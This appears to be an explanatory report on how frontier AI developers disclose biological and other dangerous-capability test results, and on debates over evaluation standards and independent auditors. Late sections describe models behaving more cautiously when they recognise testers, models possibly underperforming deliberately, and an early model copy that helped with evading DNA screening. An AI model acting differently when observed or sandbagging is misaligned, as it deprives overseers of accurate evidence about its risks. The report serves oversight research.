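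The companies often left out different details. Google DeepMind labelled the confidence intervals for its virology scores but omitted the experts' scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI included the experts' scores but didn't label their confidence intervals. Each could have fixed its omission by following another company's example. Some of the other missing details, such as the number of questions in a benchmark, were already in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

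Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and gave no expert scores, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from three papers, all released before Google DeepMind's report. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

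One of those comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took the virology test in a harder format than the single-answer one Gemini took. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch. Experts score far lower in the harder format, so a developer that simply copied the published baseline would have exaggerated its model's lead. STREAM therefore also requires developers to explain how the human test differed from the model's.

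No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. Secrecy only partly explains these omissions. OpenAI had published partly redacted biology questions in 2024, so it knew how to show what a test was like without helping an attacker. Publishing one sample question also reveals far less of a private test than publishing the whole test.

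Developers weigh many kinds of evidence together, which makes it hard to specify which results would change their conclusions. In spring 2025, OpenAI used indicative thresholds internally and Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but neither explained what combination of results would have changed its overall judgement. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publicly register a set of results that would signal a large increase in risk, without promising to treat it as binding. A developer could still decide that the results were misleading, but it would have to explain why.

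The judges helped write STREAM, and the comparison has other limits too. Because time was short, only one judge made the first assessment of the Gemini report, which was rated worst, although all three then discussed it. Reed and colleagues also chose companies that were already among the most open about these tests. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had included too little about biology and chemistry to compare.

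### The rest of the industry

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found a similar divide in its summer 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Of seven companies, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as biological or cyber terrorism. The other four were Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. The study by Reed and colleagues therefore describes the industry's leading companies as they were in 2025.

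*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. However, the 2025 edition used new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the drop does not necessarily mean that companies disclosed less. The index also covers training data, computing power and how people use the models, so it is only a rough guide to how well companies report tests.

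*Evaluation Cards* provides more direct evidence that incomplete reporting is common, since at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5 per cent of the results it grouped together. A reporting standard also cannot help when a model has no report. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

### Whose standard?

Developers have endorsed the EU's Code of Practice more clearly than any other standard. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. STREAM and PREP-Eval don't offer the legal benefit that the Code gives its signatories, and as of December 2026 no frontier developer is known to have promised to follow either.

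In their model reports, developers mostly assess their models against rules they wrote themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5 assesses the model under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in biology and cybersecurity under its own Preparedness Framework. Because OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's CB-1 have different definitions, readers may be unable to compare the companies' models even if each company follows its own framework faithfully.

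Such labels do show when a company thinks something has changed. None of the GPT-5.6 models reached "High" for AI self-improvement in June. In November, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level but left the related GPT-6.2 Sol below it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). To check that distinction, an outsider would need to know which results separated the two models and whether OpenAI set the threshold before seeing those results.

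### OpenAI's reporting in autumn 2026

OpenAI has adopted several practices that the standards recommend. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities from "additional informational assessments". STREAM similarly asks developers to identify tests that are not central to their safety assessment. This separation helps keep readers from giving a minor test too much weight. But it does not show when OpenAI sorted the tests, and a developer could move a test into the informational group after an unfavorable result.

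OpenAI also labels some tests as exploratory. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its descriptions of three of them:

- **Bio-Probe** asks the model to estimate how likely an experiment is to support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics.
- **EUREKA-Bench** asks the model to develop new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI grades a method's accuracy on held-out results separately from its novelty.
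- **Sequitur Research's test** measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a way to check its work.

The label is appropriate, because two of these tests are far too small to clear a model. If OpenAI scored each of the 21 predictions in Bio-Probe as right or wrong, a score near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Several results from the same academic may resemble one another, which would widen the margin further. In the laboratory test, even success with all three organisms would be compatible with a true success rate of only 37 per cent on similar ones.

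Small tests like these can still be worth running. Bio-Probe used unpublished results, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training, and OpenAI might learn enough to design a larger test.

OpenAI has become clearer about the virology test too. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, calls one benchmark "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". The name makes it clear that the score is not comparable with o3's 59 per cent, which came from the single-answer format. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI plots scores against reasoning effort instead of giving one number, much as AISI recommends for computing budgets, and warns that its comparison figures may differ from those in earlier cards.

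Both companies now keep public logs of changes to their cards. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. The distinction matters because good behaviour on a test that resembles the training may not carry over to new situations. OpenAI also added that observing no failures did not establish that the model was reliable across settings.

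Two days after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the model's system card, changing the effort level listed for its best result on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, from "max" to "high". Anyone trying to reproduce the result from the original card would have used the wrong setting.

These logs partly meet SPIRIT's requirement to announce amendments. But they start only when the developer publishes the card, so they don't show whether the developer dropped a test or changed a threshold before then.

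### Anthropic's missing limit

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic's November system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 describes one exercise on biological risk in detail but lacks a clear threshold. Mowshowitz, who reviews new system cards at length, agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but objects that nobody outside the company can tell what higher number would have changed that conclusion.

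In the exercise, teams worked with Mythos 5.2 on one of two scenarios, involving either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also describes persistent failures of judgement, such as overestimating the novelty of small variations on existing work.

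In the first scenario, 13 of the 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In the second, 14 of 16 thought so. People who have just used a helpful tool may misjudge how they would have managed without it, so a control group would provide better evidence. The participants also worked in teams, so their answers are weaker evidence than 16 independent opinions would be.

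Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement all round, and the low feasibility scores support that view, although the estimate of 15 working days is 79 per cent higher than the one for Opus 5.5. If the next model raises the estimate to 25 days and the best feasibility score to 5, Anthropic could call that modest too. It could prevent this by stating now which combination of results would lead it to treat a model as having reached CB-2.

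STREAM version 1 covers only benchmarks, so it would not require Anthropic to do any of this for the exercise. Developers now rely more on other kinds of evidence to assess the most serious biological risks, because models already outperform experts on older question-and-answer tests. A card could get full marks under STREAM for its benchmarks while omitting important details of the exercise that determined the developer's conclusion.

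Anthropic has something close to a falsification condition for CB-2. On 1 September it published a list of weaknesses that it considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Three weeks later, it reported that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. Anthropic published the list before the Opus 5.5 card, but it may already have had some of the newer model's results. To make the list a falsification condition, Anthropic would need to specify how many of the weaknesses a model must overcome and how to measure this.

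Anthropic does use a number when it assesses research on AI itself. The same card reports that the company's internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. In November, Mowshowitz cited a METR estimate that AI research and development inside Anthropic was accelerating by a factor of about 1.9, possibly up to 3. He rejected Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

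An exact limit is still ambiguous if people can calculate the figure compared with it in several ways. Suppose a company develops models 2.4 times as fast as before. If extra staff and computing power account for a factor of 1.3, AI accounts for the remaining 1.85 (2.4 / 1.3), which is below the limit. If they account for only 1.1, AI accounts for 2.2, which is above it. A plan would have to state the calculation as well as the limit. METR's 2024 protocol would be stricter, since it counts such uncertainty against the developer.

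The table gives an example of each of six basic disclosures from the two companies' autumn reports. The last column is an editorial assessment, not a score under STREAM.

| Disclosure | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the test | OpenAI based Bio-Probe on 21 experimental results | Too few to detect moderate differences between models |
| Uncertainty | Anthropic gave a confidence interval for Mythos 5.1's virology score | It leaves out the effect of changing the test's implementation |
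| Elicitation | Anthropic took several biology scores from a helpful-only snapshot | The card is unclear about which copy produced which score |
| Human baseline | Anthropic compared the virology score with the experts' average of 0.221 | CB-1 concerns help for people with only basic training |
| Threshold | Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI | The result depends on how much of the speed-up comes from AI |
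| Named standard | Anthropic used its own policy and compliance framework | Other companies use different definitions |

### Three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra

Outside checks can make up for some of what a model report omits. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), for example, is unusually clear about when the testers received the model and what happened next.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
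|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access |
| 30 October | It gives OpenAI preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions intended for release |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary |

SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One had no biological safeguards, and others had the full protections that ordinary users would face. SecureBio found that the model remained highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump.

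SecureBio's most important finding concerned a version of the model that had to refuse dangerous requests itself, without OpenAI's external filters. An early copy rarely refused when SecureBio asked for help evading screening, the checks meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new copy that refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected anyway, but the fix added a second layer of defence in case someone got past the filters.

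The new copy passed the same test that had exposed the problem, so it would take new requests to show that OpenAI had fixed the general weakness.

SecureBio had 15 working days between getting access and delivering its final report, fewer than the 20 in the EU's Code, and only a week with the updated versions. OpenAI then had four days, including a weekend, to consider the report before release. The summary became public 15 days after the release, so it could help outsiders judge the release decision but came too late to influence it.

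### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give some evaluators longer and closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

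OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce and Goodfire study how models work internally. Each of the four works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These terms make it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome result, but it could still redact the detail that shows why a test was weak and call it confidential. Evaluators can guard against this by stating whether any redaction affected their conclusions, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report*. OpenAI's right to request a delay is less worrying if the evaluators can refuse, or if they publish the request's date and reason.

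Because METR works inside both companies, it may notice that they interpret similar results differently, which readers of two separate system cards could easily miss. But both companies would share METR's blind spots, so it helps that OpenAI has also brought in three other organisations.

Evaluators with this much access could also record each dangerous-capability test and its threshold when the company plans it, and later list any tests that the company dropped or changed. No model report can provide this check. The company could keep the tests' content secret, but the agreements would have to let evaluators see the plans before the results and publish the list afterwards.

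## What do developers and critics object to?

Frontier developers have said little in public about why they don't register their test plans or follow STREAM. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has raised some objections, and outsiders infer others from how the companies behave. These inferred objections may be good ones, but they aren't the companies' stated positions. Many critics outside the companies worry instead that standards will make weak tests look better than they are.

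### Too little time before release

No frontier developer is known to have publicly given its release schedule as the reason it lacks a registered plan. Outsiders infer this objection from the short time between finishing a model and its planned deployment, which METR has noted is typically days or a few weeks.

Writing the plan is the quick part. If a team needs ten working days to write its first plan and two to update it for each later model, six releases in a year would take 20 days of planning. The team could do nearly all of this before the models were ready, as the UK's AI Security Institute already does.

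The objection is stronger against a separate confirmatory run. The team can't start that run until it has finished tuning, and METR's final runs usually take one or two weeks. A developer with only two weeks in total would have to cut short either the tuning or the final run. It could tune on a nearly finished version of the model, but would then have to show that the released version behaves similarly.

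Another objection is that paperwork takes time. *Evaluation Cards* argues that forms and checklists demand a lot of attention, duplicate work developers already do for system cards, and have rarely caught on. It proposes a permissive format in which a partly completed record is still useful. However, the format relies on separate registries to record most commitments made before a run, so it saves little work on registration.

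The project's researchers asked 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists which details they couldn't do without and which were just helpful. A registry could also save time by making this distinction. It could start with a few essential entries, such as the model, the test, the scoring rule and the threshold, and add others only if readers turned out to need them.

### Judgement that no threshold can replace

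Developers say they weigh many kinds of evidence together, but it is mostly outsiders who infer from this that developers can't commit to thresholds beforehand. The closest industry statement comes from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which wrote in comments to NIST in September 2025 that the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models are "far more challenging to specify ex ante" (beforehand) than those of narrow ones. This argument is about which capabilities and risks to test for. It doesn't show that a developer can't choose a threshold once it has chosen a test.

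There is still a good case for judgement. Suppose a plan requires extra safeguards if a model scores 60 per cent on a laboratory test, and the testers then discover that a third of the answer key is wrong. Following the plan exactly would make no sense. Red teamers may also discover a danger that none of the planned tests covers.

A plan written in advance can restrict a safety team's judgement, but it can also record it. Three tests that can each come out high or low have only eight possible combinations of results, so the team could write down beforehand what it would conclude from each. Ten such tests have 1,024 combinations, which is too many to list, so the team could instead state which tests matter most and which single result would be enough to require safeguards.

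PREP-Eval lets evaluators depart from the plan if they document and explain the change. A safer rule for release decisions would let staff add safeguards on their own judgement, but require an independent reviewer's agreement before they set aside a result that would require safeguards.

### Rules written for narrow AI

In its comments on NIST's outline for a standard on testing AI, the Forum cited a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays to show why one set of rules might not fit every system. Nobody can formally prove that the program is always right, but testers have a good idea of what it can do and how it can fail because it takes one kind of image and gives one kind of answer. A general-purpose model, by contrast, accepts almost any request.

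The Forum therefore asked NIST to put separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models in an appendix. It also wanted NIST to distinguish a model from the finished product. AISI reports that members of the international network agree that evaluators should test whole AI systems but haven't agreed on how to do so.

The Forum is arguing for a different standard. It supports global standards and wants NIST to feed its draft into the work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. But it recommends drawing the appendix from practices like those in its own technical reports, which let each firm set the most important numbers. An appendix written that way might require the Forum's members to do little more than they already do.

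Developers can also plan a particular test however broad a model's abilities are. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has a fixed set of questions and a scoring rule. But breadth makes it harder to know whether the developer has tested for the right dangers. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that people miss. Nobody could list such a threat in a plan, so developers need exploratory testing as well.

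### Sensitive and commercial details

Developers have openly objected to disclosure. The Forum's reporting tiers keep full threat models and elicitation details from the public. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a similar position on outside evaluators in an essay on 12 September 2026. Amodei proposed that evaluators work inside frontier companies and publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable.

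Some of this information is commercially valuable or dangerous to disclose. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) want developers to give European experts far more documentation, but accept that details such as the amount of computing used in training are often trade secrets. They suggest that outsiders could work in secure rooms on a company's premises, test the model in depth through an interface without receiving a copy, or sign enforceable confidentiality agreements. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also favour rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies. STREAM's attestation rule takes the same approach to details left out of a model report.

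Secrecy is a much weaker reason for leaving out basic facts. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), aims to let readers judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and to let other evaluators repeat it where feasible. Reporting the number of questions, the threshold and the date the developer chose it would serve those aims without helping attackers or competitors much.

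Two academics whom Krywko interviewed criticized Amodei's redaction rule. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks that a company that starts by reserving the right to redact has already failed on safety. That goes too far, because without any redactions an evaluator might publish a working jailbreak. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Her concern is harder to answer, since almost anything about a company's methods could count as proprietary. An independent person could settle disputed redactions, so that the company would not have the final say.

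### Standards that come too early

Paskov and colleagues want standards for evaluations but warn against rigid ones. They write that in a young and fast-changing field, standards are "insufficient and potentially even harmful" unless somebody keeps adapting them. Standards may leave evaluators less freedom to experiment with new methods, and the extra procedures could discourage people from entering a field that already lacks skilled staff.

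The virology test shows how a standard could preserve a weak method. If a rule in early 2025 had required the single-answer format, OpenAI would have complied, and o3 would still have looked no better than o1. SecureBio would then have needed to persuade a standards committee, as well as OpenAI, that the harder format was better.

As a remedy, Paskov and colleagues propose a permanent taskforce of independent experts within the bodies set up by the EU's AI Act. It would publish updated standards regularly, for example every 12 months or after an expert alert, and identify tests for which a standard would not improve safety. It would also vet outside evaluators and audit the methods and results of tests, including developers' own. One of its aims would be to make tests portable, so that different organisations can easily run the same test on their own equipment.

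The taskforce could sit within the Act's Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or within the Advisory Forum, which can include company experts. The Panel would be the better choice for a body that audits developers, provided the taskforce could still consult their staff. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the European Commission has appointed the Panel's experts, so the Panel could host the taskforce, but the taskforce would still have to be set up.

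Four new frontier models came out during a single eight-week laboratory trial, so even a standard updated yearly could be well out of date before its next revision. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the need for consensus and rules on conflicts of interest could slow the taskforce. They also suggest considering alternatives, such as mandatory information sharing, shared testing infrastructure and rewards for people who find new risks.

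Rules about disclosure should age better than rules about method. A requirement to use one answer format becomes outdated when a better format appears, but a requirement to state and justify the format stays useful. STREAM mostly sets disclosure requirements.

Rules about method depend on agreement among evaluators, who have begun to seek it. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that there was little scientific consensus on how to test for particular safety concerns. In May 2025 RAND still described its suggestions as "preliminary". A project called Evals-Consensus then consulted the public and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In June 2026 the AI Evaluation Digest reported the project's first guidance, which recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting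 evaluations. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it.

Signatures show that people support the guidance as a whole, but not how strongly experts agree on each practice. ALTER (2026), an Israeli research organisation whose staff worked on the project, wrote in its mid-year update that the paper with the results was still being written. It expects the paper to clarify agreement and disagreement rather than give a final answer. The detailed ratings will matter most for practices that take effort, such as writing an analysis plan in advance, because it is easy to sign a statement in favour of good documentation.

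### Credit for a completed checklist

An official with 20 model reports to read might focus on those with missing items. The report on the invented model Heron 2 would then get little attention, because it scored 20 out of 20 under STREAM despite including a test with only one prompt.

Paskov and colleagues warn that standards could create a false sense of security in this way, and might also draw attention and money away from better ways of managing risk. They do not claim to have observed either effect. They add that it will be hard to assess whether standards work, which makes misplaced confidence more likely to last.

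Outside assessment can have the same weakness. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. A company could truthfully announce that experts had examined its model, even if they lacked the time or the right information to find a problem.

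Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor given a million documents can't get anything done, just like an auditor given none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people. For example, an auditor might learn more by asking the researcher who wrote Heron 2's only prompt why there was no second one than by reading the rest of the file.

Working closely with staff can also compromise evaluators' independence. Edwards calls giving auditors desks inside the company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo expects auditors to find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about the field's independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators. Companies could rotate the evaluators, and an organisation that had not worked on site could review their conclusions.

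These objections are not a good reason to disclose less, because the completed checklist revealed Heron 2's single prompt. To keep readers from treating the score as a verdict on the model, a developer could publish the checklist with a short statement in which an independent expert says whether the evidence supports the conclusion and gives the best reason to doubt it.

### Proving that a capability is absent

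Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, object that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one, and better reporting cannot change that. A failure shows only that the model failed with the methods the testers tried.

They cite a test of whether models could exploit buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of them. When researchers on Project Naptime gave the same model better software, it exploited 71 per cent in one attempt and 100 per cent in several. A developer with a rule-out threshold of 50 per cent would have cleared the model after the first test, even if it had registered its plan.

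A model may also pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and a model succeeds at each one half the time. It would complete the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵), which would look reassuring to anyone who saw only the overall score. If a user supplied manuals that raised its success on each step to 80 per cent, it would complete the attack about 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵).

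By the same arithmetic, some failures are better evidence than others. A model that succeeds at each step only 10 per cent of the time would still almost never complete all five steps of the attack if the manuals tripled that rate (0.3⁵ is about 0.2 per cent). Developers who want to rule out a danger should therefore report the model's success rate on each step as well as on the whole task.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out everything a model can do. METR's 2024 protocol was more optimistic about what a month of work without large gains can show, but still called it only moderately good evidence. A month of failed attempts should count for more if several teams used different methods, and for less if the model came close to succeeding.

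The type of danger matters too. To assess misuse, testers only have to find what attackers could find, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle. Testers have an advantage over most attackers because they can use a model without safeguards and train it further. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them. Testers are also more likely to outdo an amateur than a government with a large budget and its own specialists.

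The problem is worse for a model that might act against its developer's wishes, because it could use abilities that no human had brought out. It might also underperform deliberately. Extra training could counter this for tasks where people can supply examples of success, but not for skills that no human has. The model could also do harm during training or while its developer used it internally, before any pre-release test began.

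Some developers instead test for an easier ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, as an early warning. This works only if the gap between the two is large enough for a test to fall between them. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase in training compute, and the dangerous ability needs only twice as much compute as the easier one, both could appear between two tests. Barnett and Thiergart don't think evaluations can reliably forecast what future models will do. The forecasts that STREAM requests therefore help show what a developer expects, but they are a poor basis for delaying safeguards.

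Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluations can show the latest point at which a developer must act, and give governments shared evidence for their decisions, but they object to relying on evaluations as the main way of ensuring safety. A reporting standard could take account of this objection by requiring developers to word a negative result as a record of the testing, such as "Three specialists spent four weeks and $50,000 on computing, and the model never scored above 20 per cent", instead of "The model cannot do this", which may prove false if someone later finds a better method.

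### Methods that age faster than standards

Krywko reported in September 2026 that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, and that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. One of his examples is an August study in which the nonprofit lab Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason longer and more critically.

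Models' ability to recognise their users is a problem for safety testing, because the tester may be the sort of person who makes a model more careful. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that these signs are no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. An unchanged protocol that checks the model's reasoning for these signs would therefore be less useful for newer models.

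Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't recognise that it is being observed. Steinhardt isn't convinced by having people review a random sample of interactions, because this doesn't let them anticipate new problems. With random sampling, reviewers might also have to read tens of thousands of conversations to see one rare failure. Tests designed to provoke a failure can find it much sooner, but the model may recognise them as tests.

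A plan can partly address the problem by varying who the user appears to be. Testers could present the user as an ordinary customer in a randomly chosen half of the runs and as an AI lab employee in the other half, then report both results. Few people would have thought to require this in a standard written two years earlier. Similarly, NAAIMES (2026) left tests of agents out of its July guide because they raise additional methodological questions, even though many of the most worrying capabilities now involve agents.

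Standards bodies could respond by keeping the lasting rules, such as dating the plan and disclosing changes, in a short core document. They could put advice on particular methods in a separate annex with an expiry date, so evaluators would know when to stop relying on it. Someone with the right expertise would still have to update the annex. Chiodo says an audit team needs expertise to match every role on the development team, and that any role without a counterpart can't be audited. People with those skills would be in demand for writing standards, running audits and building the next model.
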